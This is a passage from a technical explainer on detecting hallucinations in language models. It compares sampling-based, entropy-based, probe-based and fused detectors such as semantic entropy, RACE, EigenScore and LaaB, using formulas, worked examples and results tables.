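*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The prompted version clearly performed best, but it needs a language model call for every sentence-sample pair. It was also the less robust of the two versions that Cheng and colleagues tried with added reasoning. Another weakness of scoring whole sentences is that each gets a single score even if only part of it is wrong. For example, "The Earth is closest to the Sun in July, at about 147 million kilometres" has the right distance but the wrong month.

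### Semantic entropy: measuring the spread of meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which scores the whole set of answers rather than any single one. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups.

To group the answers, an NLI model checks entailment in both directions. "It happens in January" and "January is when it happens" entail each other, so they belong together. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. With K answers, a group c that contains n(c) of them has the share p(c) = n(c)/K, and the entropy is

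H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

For the ten answers above, the groups have 6, 3 and 1 members:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

This value is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Li, Dai and Li use logarithms to base 2, which would give 1.30 bits for the same answers, so a threshold from one paper may not work with another paper's code. For ten answers, the value ranges from 0 when all have the same meaning to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all have different meanings.

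The version that uses token probabilities replaces these counts with the sum of the answers' probabilities in each group. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) defines the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

The entropy would still be 0.90 if six answers said "January" and three said "summer". Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, while SelfCheckGPT scores a single answer. If the response being tested is "January", SelfCheckGPT gives it 0.4 when six of the ten samples agree and 0.7 when only three do, but the entropy is the same in both cases. Semantic entropy therefore can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

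Farquhar and colleagues intend semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, their term for errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, such as a wrong guess at an obscure footballer's birthday. The mistaken belief that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer may not be a confabulation, because a model that learned the myth can repeat it every time.

The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. A strict two-way entailment test separates "early January" from "January", because the first entails the second but not the reverse. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a person's and found that they agreed on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs of answers. Small mistakes matter when there are few samples. If ten answers all mean the same and the program wrongly separates one, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33.

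Questions with several acceptable answers can produce high entropy even when the model's answer is correct and the samples are grouped correctly. Li, Dai and Li give the example of a question asking for one reason South Carolina seceded. The model's answer, the preservation of slavery, matched the reference, but some samples said "states' rights", so the entropy was high. They blame such questions for the weaker results on NQ-Open.

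*OpenHalDet* ran both methods on the same five samples per question, at a temperature of 1.0. The table compares them with perplexity, which needs only one response. The values are AUROC × 100, averaged over eight question-answering datasets and two sets of mathematical word problems.

| Model | Questions: SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | Questions: semantic entropy | Questions: perplexity | Maths: SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | Maths: semantic entropy | Maths: perplexity |
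|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.69 | 62.50 | 75.99 | 80.97 | 50.90 | 78.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.80 | 65.96 | 71.24 | 76.64 | 51.64 | 66.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.57 | 58.96 | 66.64 | 68.24 | 58.26 | 63.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.91 | 58.68 | 67.20 | 61.08 | 61.55 | 77.60 |

On ordinary questions, perplexity beat both sampling methods for all four models. Sampling five extra answers is therefore not always more useful than checking the token probabilities of the first. In mathematics, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT did best for three models, while semantic entropy was close to chance for the two Llamas. Semantic entropy probably did poorly because the responses are worked solutions. Two correct solutions seldom entail each other sentence for sentence, so each solution may end up in its own group whether its final number is right or wrong. Grouping only the final numbers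 would avoid this.

### SINdex: allowing for loose groups

*SINdex* (2025) groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and then takes account of how tightly each group holds together. It multiplies a group's share by the average cosine similarity between its members, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way:

p′(c) = p(c) × average similarity within c

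SINdex = −Σ_c p′(c) ln p′(c)

Ten identical answers still score 0. Ten answers in one group with an average similarity of 0.95 score 0.05, so looser agreement counts as slightly more uncertain.

This adjusted entropy can be lower than the ordinary one, and it can rise as the groups become tighter, because the adjusted shares no longer add up to 1. The paper argues that neither can happen. For ten answers in five groups of two, the ordinary entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, but with an average similarity of 0.9 in each group SINdex gives 1.54. Because −p ln p is largest at p = 0.37, looser agreement within any group with a smaller share than that lowers the score. The effect is modest when the program only groups very similar answers, but on questions with many small groups the adjustment moves the score in the wrong direction.

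### When the answers agree and the reasoning does not

All of these scores can miss disagreement in the reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered the question "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" four times. Three of the answers were New York City, which counts as a hallucination. In one chain of reasoning, the model identified the company as Smith Barney, and in another as a firm that became part of Ogilvy. In a third, it considered Procter & Gamble before settling on "Smith & Nance".

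New York is a reasonable guess for the headquarters of almost any large American company, so reasoning chains that disagree about the company can still agree about the city. Similarly, when asked which season the Earth is closest to the Sun, one chain might place the closest approach in June and another in August, and both would answer "summer".

Reasoning chains can differ without contradicting each other. One could reach "January" from the date itself, and another from the fact that the Sun looks slightly larger in January than in July. A contradiction between steps is more suspicious, because it means at least one of the chains contains an error.

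### How RACE compares reasoning paths

To use this evidence, Wang and colleagues built a detector, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation). It generates a main response at temperature 0 and five more at temperature 1.0, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.

The traces are too messy to compare directly. A reasoning model may consider three companies before choosing one as its answer, and a checker would find contradictions with the guesses it abandoned. RACE therefore gives the question, trace and answer to a small language model, the extractor, which returns a short list of the steps that led to the answer.

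An earlier preprint of the same work, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), describes how the researchers trained this extractor. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote six summaries of each trace, with instructions to stay faithful to the trace even where it contained errors. A summary that silently corrected a mistake would destroy the evidence of it. The researchers picked a short summary from those that led Qwen to the trace's own answer, and kept it only if an NLI model gave every step an entailment score above 0.9 against the original trace. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 of these examples.

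RACE then calculates four scores. In the formulas, Q is the question, C_main is the list of steps extracted from the main response, C_i and A_i are the steps and the answer from sample i, and N is the number of samples.

Reasoning consistency measures how strongly the samples contradict the main chain:

S_CC = Σ_j w_j × (1/N) Σ_i δ(step j of C_main, C_i)

Here δ is an NLI model's estimate of the probability that the sampled chain contradicts the step. The weight w_j reflects the extractor's attention to step j when it reads the main answer, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the main chain has three steps, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3: the Earth's distance from the Sun changes, this causes the seasons, and so the Earth is closest in summer. If two of five samples attribute the seasons to the tilt of the axis and answer "January", the average values of δ for the three steps might be 0,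 0.4 and 0.4. The score is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Answer uncertainty, S_AA, is the SINdex score of the sampled answers.

Reasoning–answer alignment tests whether the main chain leads to the answers that the model gave in the other runs:

S_CA = (1/N) Σ_i H̄(A_i | Q, C_main)

H̄ is a model's average entropy per token over A_i, given the question and the main chain. RACE computes H̄ with the extractor, so the method also works when the original model is available only through an API. The score therefore reflects the extractor's uncertainty, and some of RACE's gain may come from using a second model.

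Internal coherence compares the main trace with its own summary:

S_Coh = (number of entities in the trace but missing from C_main) / (number of entities in the trace)

Entities are names of people, places, organisations and the like. If a trace mentions ten entities and four of them remain in the extracted steps, the score is 0.6, a sign that the model tried many ideas it didn't use.

The error score is the plain sum S_AA + S_CA + S_CC + S_Coh. Wang and colleagues motivate it with an identity for the joint uncertainty of the reasoning R and the answer A:

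H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)

RACE matches its first three scores to the three terms on the right and adds coherence as an extra. The match is loose because S_CA measures the uncertainty about the answer once the reasoning is known. That resembles H(A | R, Q), which already equals H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q), so adding S_AA counts uncertainty about the answer twice. The four scores also have different scales, so equal weights do not give them equal influence. RACE is best understood as a sum of four plausible warning signs, and the case for it depends on how well it detects hallucinations.

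### What the reasoning adds

On HotpotQA with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, RACE reached an AUROC of 81.01, compared with 78.19 for SINdex, the best method that uses only answers. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because with HotpotQA's 7,405 questions the sampling error is about one point. Across seven reasoning models and four datasets, RACE beat every answer-only method in 27 of 28 comparisons. It took about 50% longer than generating a single answer.

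The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 77.40, SINdex 79.16 and semantic entropy 80.33. SQuAD gives the model a passage that contains the answer, so there may be less reasoning to compare.

The table separates the contributions on HotpotQA. "Raw traces" means the same four scores without the extraction step.

| Model | SINdex alone | Reasoning consistency alone | Four scores, raw traces | RACE |
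|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.50 | 74.98 | 75.48 | 77.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.98 | 75.49 | 75.58 | 78.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.17 | 79.81 | 76.82 | 79.73 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 74.18 | 76.76 | 75.23 | 77.93 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.19 | 79.46 | 79.09 | 81.01 |

Comparing the extracted reasoning steps worked better for all five models than SINdex, which measures how far the answers agree. The other three scores added nothing for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where reasoning consistency alone scored 79.81 and the full method scored 79.73. They added one to three points for the other models. Internal coherence contributed least. It scored between 51 and 57 on its own, and removing it lowered the full method's score by less than half a point.

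Extraction accounts for much of the improvement. With QwQ-32B, the four scores gained 0.9 points over SINdex on raw traces and another 1.9 after extraction. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also tested simply adding a consistency score for the raw traces to SINdex. This lowered the AUROC in 18 of 24 comparisons with reasoning models, including all six on SQuAD, where it fell by 2.8 to 15.7 points. A detector can therefore perform worse with more text than with the answers alone if it doesn't distinguish abandoned guesses from steps that the answer depends on.

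An untrained Llama-3.1-8B with the same prompt can also do the extraction. On NQ-Open, the trained extractor beat it by one point or less for four models, but by 5.7 points for QwQ-32B. The trained extractor also wrote about 85 to 100 tokens per trace, compared with more than 330 for the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues tuned the four weights used to combine the scores on a fifth of the questions and tested them on the rest. This raised the AUROC by 3.2 and 4.5 points on NQ-Open for the two models they tried, but by only 0.4 and 1.3 on HotpotQA. The best weights differed between models and datasets, so a builder with labelled questions should tune them on the intended task.

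The preprint also replaces SINdex with other measures of answer agreement while keeping the three reasoning scores. Combined with those scores, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT rose from 69.96 to 79.51 for QwQ-32B on HotpotQA. The average similarity between the answers' embeddings, which needs no grouping, did slightly better than SINdex in this role for all five models. A simple measure of answer agreement is therefore enough if the detector also compares the extracted steps.

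## Combining sampled outputs with internal states

Running an open-weight model ten times on the question about the Earth and the Sun produces ten answers and, for each answer, hidden states for every token at every layer. Semantic entropy uses only the answers, and a probe usually uses the hidden states from just one of them. Detectors that use both answers and hidden states differ mainly in how much they process each before combining them.

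| Design | Text it needs | What it joins | Marked answers for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Several answers | Two finished error scores | Yes, for a supervised probe |
| Classifier over many features | Several answers, often with a paraphrase and a chain of thought | Dozens of scores | Yes |
| Disagreement among hidden states | Several answers | One vector per answer | No |
| Learned fusion | A few texts of different kinds | Vectors of different kinds | Yes, usually more |

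### A probe and a disagreement score

The simplest design runs two complete detectors and adds their scores:

s = w × (disagreement among samples) + (1 − w) × (probe's error score)

Both scores must be on the same scale. Dividing the semantic entropy of ten answers by its maximum, 2.30 nats, gives it the same range as a probability. The weight w can be fixed at 0.5, or the builder can fit it to labeled answers. If hidden states are not accessible, the model's stated confidence can replace the probe.

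SAPLMA is a common supervised probe, which Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use as a baseline in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*. They pass the question and response through the model together, record the last token's hidden state and train a small neural network to classify it. HaloScope, another probe, doesn't need labelled answers. It uses the geometry of the hidden states to estimate which unlabelled responses are likely to be hallucinations, then trains a classifier on those estimates.

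Error detection also depends on which token the probe reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that information about truthfulness is in specific tokens, and that probing those tokens improves error detection significantly.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combine an entropy score with a probe through logistic regression, which learns the weights:

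r = σ(b₀ + b₁ × entropy score + b₂ × probe's error score), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose training gives b₀ = −2, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = 3. The model gives the wrong answer "summer" all ten times to one question and the right answer all ten times to another, so the entropy is zero for both. If the probe's scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the combined scores are 0.60 and 0.20. Phillips and colleagues saw this pattern with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. Many right and wrong answers had an entropy near zero, but their probe scores varied, and the wrong answers often scored higher.

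Their probe reads the model's representation of the prompt, so it predicts whether the model will get the question right. Like semantic entropy, it gives the same score whether the model then answers "summer" or "January". SAPLMA can distinguish the two answers because it also reads the response.

The table shows AUROC × 100 on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between the two scores.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Correlation |
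|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.4 | 81.3 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.4 | 88.8 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 82.3 | 75.0 | 0.50 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much combining the scores could help. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, averaging two equally good scores widens the gap between the curves, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores within each group. For Gemma, this raises the AUROC from 75 to about 80 if ρ is 0.34, and to 83 if it is zero. For Ministral, an equal average would do no better than semantic entropy alone, and the best weights would add only about a point. The correlations in the table cover right and wrong answers together. Those within each group are probably lower, so the real gains could be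 somewhat larger.

Averaged over the four models, the combination had a higher AUROC than entropy alone on all three of their datasets. It is especially useful in a system that refuses to answer when the risk is high. If 20% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, a threshold on entropy can't bring the error rate below 20%, because it accepts either all of those answers or none. In a test of Ministral on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could not reach a 15% error rate while still answering a useful share of the questions. Adding the probe allowed the system to reach a lower error rate. The benefit was less reliable for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the probe was also harder to calibrate.

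Phillips and colleagues fitted the weights on the same questions they had used to train the probe. The probe looks more reliable on those questions than it will on new ones, so the regression may give it too much weight. To avoid this, a builder can train the probe on four fifths of the marked answers and score the remaining fifth, then repeat with a different fifth held out each time until every answer has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

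### Switching between scores

A detector can also switch to a second score in cases where the first doesn't work. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this on models accessed through APIs, so they used token probabilities instead of hidden states. Their "Gated" detector uses an entropy-based score when the ten samples fall into two or more groups by meaning. When all ten share one meaning, it uses a classifier trained on the token probabilities.

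The switch matters because sampled answers often share a single meaning even when they are wrong. This happened in 39% of the hallucinated cases on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on a set of financial summaries. On the summaries, the Gated detector therefore relied almost entirely on the token classifier, which had fewer than 171 training examples. With GPT-5.4, the detector scored 40.9 on the summaries, worse than chance.

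The rule as printed also ranks scores from two different scales together. Ten answers that split nine to one have an entropy of 0.33, so they would rank as safer than ten identical answers that the token classifier gives a probability of 0.4. A builder who uses a switch should first convert both scores into probabilities of error.

Their "Stacked" detector avoids the switch by giving a classifier both kinds of features for every question. It came first in nearly half of the comparisons across four models. With GPT-5.4, however, training-free methods came first or tied for first on six of the seven datasets. No dataset had more than 200 questions, and the leading method's confidence interval always overlapped at least one competitor's.

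### A classifier over many features

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, published in June 2026, extend this approach to 31 features. For each question, Mistral-7B produces about 29 pieces of text:

- one answer without random sampling
- five sampled answers, and twenty more for a separate set of features
- one answer after a chain of thought
- one paraphrase of the question, and one answer to it

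The features include semantic entropy, the similarity between the direct and the reasoned answer, how stable the answer is when the question is paraphrased, and the entropy of individual tokens. LightGBM combines these features into one score by building many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The trees can learn interactions between features, such as counting identical samples as evidence against hallucination only if the paraphrased question gets the same answer.

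BEACON's 31 features include token probabilities but no hidden states, although its abstract describes it as working purely from text. A separate version with 15 features uses text alone. Someone with an open-weight model could add a probe's score as a feature.

On all seven datasets pooled together, BEACON reached an AUROC of 81.2, compared with 59.5 for semantic entropy. Within each dataset, it did much worse:

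| Dataset | Wrong answers | BEACON's AUROC within the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 27.0% | 54.1 |
| TriviaQA | 29.7% | 64.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.5% | 75.1 |
| PopQA | 72.0% | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | 81.0% | 57.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.5% | 56.3 |
| MuSiQue | 85.0% | 64.7 |

The pooled figure exceeds all seven because it also compares answers across datasets. A classifier can rank a wrong MuSiQue answer above a right BoolQ answer just by recognising the type of question. With the sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list, a "detector" that knew only which dataset a question came from would reach an AUROC of about 78. (The listed sizes add up to 6,017 questions, not the stated 7,617, so this is approximate.)

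Bera and colleagues rescaled the features separately for each dataset, which removes differences between the averages but can leave other clues to which dataset an answer came from. An entropy of zero, for example, becomes a different number in each dataset, and a decision tree can learn to recognise that number. The figures within datasets, from 54 to 75, are therefore a better guide to how well BEACON separates right answers from wrong ones, although those classifiers had less training data. The labels are also uncertain, because an answer counted as right if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer, and a wrong date may pass that test.

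A builder can check for a shortcut like this by giving it to the detector first, then testing whether the other features still help. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that process images. Several internal scores depended heavily on a token's position in the output, so the paper's baseline predicts errors from position. Logistic regression then combined that baseline with groups of scores. The first group, which depended most on position, added nothing, but each of the next three improved the result.

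A large set of features should also beat a cheap score from one response. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose one that uses both the mean and the maximum entropy of an answer's tokens:

CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

Among tokens in answers known to be correct, F₀(x) is the share with entropy of at most x. Taking the maximum preserves the brief spike at a false claim. Across eight question-answering datasets and ten models, there was no statistically significant difference between CES and methods that sample several answers.

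CES also rises with answer length. If an answer's tokens were independent draws from the reference distribution, F₀(maximum entropy) would average m/(m + 1) for m tokens, or 0.91 for ten tokens and 0.98 for forty. A long correct answer may therefore look riskier than a short one. Anyone who uses CES as a baseline should compare it with answer length alone.

### EigenScore: disagreement among hidden states

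Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare the samples through the hidden states that produced them. Their EigenScore works as follows:

1. Sample K responses to one question. Chen and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 0.5.
2. For each response, take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer, and subtract the average of that vector's own entries. Call the result z_i.
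3. Build a K × K matrix G in which entry (i, j) is the dot product of z_i and z_j.
4. Compute

E = (1/K) ln det(G + αI) = (1/K) Σ_i ln λ_i

Here I is the identity matrix, the λ_i are the eigenvalues of G + αI, and α is a small constant, set to 0.001 in their tests. For two vectors, the determinant of G is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. The area is zero when the vectors point the same way, and α keeps the logarithm finite in that case.

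With two samples and vectors of length 1, the determinant is 1.001² − c², where c is the cosine between the vectors:

| Cosine | Determinant | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | −3.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0219 | −1.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.7520 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 1.0020 | 0.00 |

A higher score means more disagreement. "Early January" and "January" can have similar vectors without being identical, so EigenScore doesn't need to sort them into groups. It needs marked answers only to choose a threshold.

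The score depends on the number of samples and the length of the vectors. Ten identical unit vectors score −5.99 and two score −3.11, so a threshold set for one number of samples will not work for another. The formula doesn't normalise the vectors, so doubling the length of two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 raises the score from −1.91 to −0.56, even though the angle between them hasn't changed.

On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 80.4 on CoQA, a set of conversations about text passages, and 81.5 on SQuAD. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the samples share, scored 74.8 and 74.9 on the same datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity scored slightly higher than EigenScore (83.6 vs. 82.7).

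Later comparisons are less favourable to EigenScore. In *OpenHalDet*, it averaged only 59 to 64 on question answering across four newer models. That benchmark used five samples and averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens, which Chen and colleagues had found works less well than taking the last token. But Mi and colleagues used fifteen samples and still found EigenScore weaker than SelfCheckGPT on average for all four of their models. Comparing samples' hidden states therefore isn't necessarily better than comparing their text.

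Chen and colleagues also clip extreme activations while the model generates its samples, to make it less likely to repeat a wrong answer with confidence. For each neuron in the next-to-last layer, they limit values that fall in the top or bottom 0.2% of a stored set of activations. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points, but the gain is measured over all errors, so it does not show how many repeated errors the clipping exposed. If every sample still gives the same wrong answer, the vectors stay close together and the score stays low, whereas a second model's hidden states might differ.

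### Why different vectors cannot be compared directly

EigenScore can compare its vectors because they all come from the same layer of the same model after the same question. An answer's hidden state and a vector for a piece of reasoning do not match in this way. Song and colleagues call this mismatch the "Representational Alignment Barrier".

In a simplified example with two-entry vectors, doubt about an answer could show up in the hidden state as (1, 0), while a false step in the reasoning shows up as (0, 1). Both indicate an error, yet the cosine between them is zero, as if they were unrelated. A matrix that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) would align them, but the detector has to learn that matrix from examples.

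With vectors of 4,096 entries, a full matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, whereas TruthfulQA has 817 questions. Smaller matrices and regularisation help, but a learned fusion still has more than enough capacity to memorise its training data. The weighted sum avoids this problem, but it reduces each detector's output to a single number, which can't be used to locate a hallucination within the answer.

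### Learned fusion in Song and colleagues' detector

Song and colleagues train one network on vectors from the direct answer, the chain of thought and the question inferred back from the direct answer:

1. The language model generates the three texts, each up to 300 tokens long.
2. The program splits the chain into clauses and obtains a vector for each from the same language model. A small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads these vectors in order and condenses the whole chain into one vector, h.
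3. The program collects vectors for the original question, the direct answer and the inferred question, and adds a tag that identifies each one's role. An attention layer lets these vectors influence one another. Call the result H.
4. A gate computes a number g between 0 and 1 from H and multiplies h by it. If H suggests that the chain is unreliable or irrelevant, the network can learn to make g small.
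5. Cross-attention uses H to query the gated chain vector.
6. A classifier turns the result into a verdict.

Cross-attention is meant to find where the answer and the reasoning disagree. For each vector in H, it computes weights over the chain's vectors and returns their weighted average. The weights must add up to 1, and step 2 leaves only one vector for the chain, so that vector's weight is always 1, whatever H contains. With the formulas as printed, cross-attention therefore can't single out one clause, and H affects its output only through the gate. Song and colleagues show a map of attention between an answer and parts of its chain, so their program probably keeps more vectors than the formulas do, but they don't explain how.

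Like a probe, the network learns which patterns of vectors accompany wrong answers. No part of it checks whether one step follows from another. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels it learns from, and human experts settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

### What the fused detector gains

The table shows AUROC × 100. V-STaR, a trained verifier, represents methods that check reasoning, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

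| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B: TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B: TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Llama-2-7B: TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B: TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 59.66 ± 1.69 | 62.36 ± 1.38 | 59.72 ± 1.91 | 57.41 ± 1.71 | 60.32 ± 1.83 | 58.64 ± 2.02 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 55.08 ± 1.15 | 74.65 ± 0.92 | 67.98 ± 1.28 | 52.95 ± 1.20 | 73.22 ± 1.01 | 62.36 ± 1.35 |
| Semantic entropy | 64.72 ± 1.26 | 75.68 ± 0.88 | 58.36 ± 1.46 | 62.17 ± 1.32 | 73.65 ± 0.77 | 57.46 ± 1.53 |
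| V-STaR | 63.91 ± 0.93 | 71.09 ± 1.15 | 76.55 ± 1.21 | 61.28 ± 1.12 | 68.83 ± 1.33 | 74.38 ± 1.25 |
| HaloScope | 79.31 ± 2.33 | 81.52 ± 2.08 | 70.36 ± 2.46 | 78.64 ± 2.25 | 77.40 ± 1.98 | 65.79 ± 2.31 |
| Fused detector | 84.03 ± 1.69 | 85.68 ± 1.71 | 79.15 ± 1.68 | 82.42 ± 1.63 | 79.46 ± 1.87 | 76.83 ± 2.06 |

Song and colleagues motivate the design by contrasting HaloScope with V-STaR. On Qwen, HaloScope scores 15 points higher on TruthfulQA, while V-STaR scores 6 points higher on mathematics. The fused detector beats both methods on both tasks. They conclude that probes miss logical errors and that reasoning checks miss factual ones.

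That conclusion rests largely on two detectors. SAPLMA is also a probe, and its results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K are almost the same. In *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA did slightly better on mathematics than on question answering for three of the four models:

| Model | SAPLMA: questions | SAPLMA: maths | HaloScope: questions | HaloScope: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.03 | 83.32 | 60.57 | 63.95 |
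| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.04 | 76.47 | 60.89 | 64.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.88 | 75.49 | 59.23 | 68.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.98 | 77.18 | 56.64 | 69.86 |

The two sources also rank the probes in opposite orders. HaloScope beats SAPLMA by 7 to 21 points in Song and colleagues' table, but loses to it by 15 to 22 points on question answering in *OpenHalDet*. The models and some of the datasets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a reversal this large suggests that the results depend heavily on how each team trained and configured the probes. The fused detector learns from marked answers, so the natural comparison is with a well-trained supervised probe. If SAPLMA could reach about 80 on Song and colleagues' questions too, much of the fused detector's advantage over internal evidence alone would disappear.

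The fused detector beats the best baseline in all six comparisons, by 2.06 to 4.72 points. The ranges given by the ± figures overlap in all but two, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA with Qwen. Song and colleagues don't say whether these figures are standard deviations, standard errors or something else, so the overlap isn't a formal test. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the smaller gains could be noise.

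In the ablation, removing any of the three sources of evidence lowered the AUROC. On TruthfulQA, the complete detector was 4.12 points better than "the best component". These results suggest that the three sources aren't redundant, but they don't show that the attention layers are necessary, because the ablation doesn't include a simpler way to combine the same evidence, such as logistic regression over three scores.

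The results also provide little evidence about the value of more samples. The detector uses one direct answer and one chain of thought, so it combines different kinds of evidence but does not measure how often the model's answer would change if sampled again. Song and colleagues do not report how much compute the detector needs or compare detectors allowed to generate the same amount of text, so three direct answers or two chains of thought might have helped as much. Both models tested have about 7 billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the size of the gain on a current model is unknown.

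### LaaB: linking an answer to the model's own judgement

LaaB (Logical Consistency-as-a-Bridge; Mi and colleagues, May 2026) combines two kinds of evidence without comparing their vectors. After the model answers a question, LaaB prompts it to judge whether the answer is correct with a "yes" or a "no". Because that judgement can also be wrong, LaaB trains one probe on the hidden states behind the answer and another on those behind the judgement.

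A logical rule connects the two probes:

| Model's judgement of its answer | Is the judgement right? | The answer is |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | yes | right |
| "Yes" | no | wrong |
| "No" | yes | wrong |
| "No" | no | right |

Suppose the model answers "summer" and then says "yes" when asked whether that is correct. If the judgement probe gives a probability of 0.7 that this "yes" is wrong, the answer must have the same probability of being wrong. If the answer probe gives only 0.5, a penalty during training pulls the two figures closer together. Both figures are probabilities of the same event, so the representation mismatch doesn't arise. The rule also reduces labelling work, because marking the answer as right or wrong shows whether the judgement was right.

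A poor probe could make a good one less accurate, so LaaB weights the penalty for each probe. Suppose one probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. The weaker probe's penalty is weighted by ln(1 + 0.9/0.3), or 1.39, and the stronger probe's by ln(1 + 0.3/0.9), or 0.29. The penalty therefore has a larger effect on the weaker probe.

After training, LaaB keeps only the answer probe, so it can check a new answer without a second sample or a judgement. The table shows what this training added to SAPLMA, averaged over four datasets. An F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

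| Model | Macro F1, SAPLMA → with LaaB | Accuracy, SAPLMA → with LaaB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.93 → 75.20 | 75.41 → 77.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.78 → 73.87 | 79.65 → 81.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.89 → 76.39 | 78.20 → 80.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.86 → 74.80 | 74.94 → 75.81 |

The gains were small, but macro F1 rose in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. LaaB was less consistent with probes that use attention patterns or token probabilities. On MMLU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, it lowered the attention probe's macro F1 from 72.74 to 70.96.

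Mi and colleagues also tested a version that keeps both probes and asks for a judgement on every new answer. For SAPLMA on the smaller Llama, this raised accuracy by another 0.8 points on average but nearly doubled the computation needed to run the language model. Most of LaaB's benefit therefore comes from training a better probe, and the deployed detector still works from a single response.

The improvement was larger on unfamiliar questions. When Mi and colleagues trained the detector on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, LaaB raised SAPLMA's macro F1 by 2.6 to 4.3 points. The logical rule may make the probe rely less on patterns that are specific to one dataset and not reflected in the judgement. The detector still needed relevant training data. On MMLU, it scored 59.31 after training on the other three datasets and 71.77 after training on MMLU itself.

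## How many samples are worth paying for

If a model answers "summer" to the question about the Earth and the Sun with probability p, the chance that k further samples all repeat that answer is p^k. The table gives this chance for four values of p, and the number of further samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one different answer.

| p | All repeat, k = 4 | All repeat, k = 9 | All repeat, k = 14 | Samples for a 95% chance |
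|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 299 |

Drawing more samples quickly exposes errors that vary between samples but rarely exposes those the model keeps repeating, and most sets of questions produce both. If a model gives 100 wrong answers and repeats 40 of them half the time, 30 nine times in ten and 30 every time, one further sample contradicts about 23 of them. The next three samples expose another 25, the next five about 10 and the five after that about 5. The 30 errors that the model repeats every time stay hidden however many samples the detector draws.

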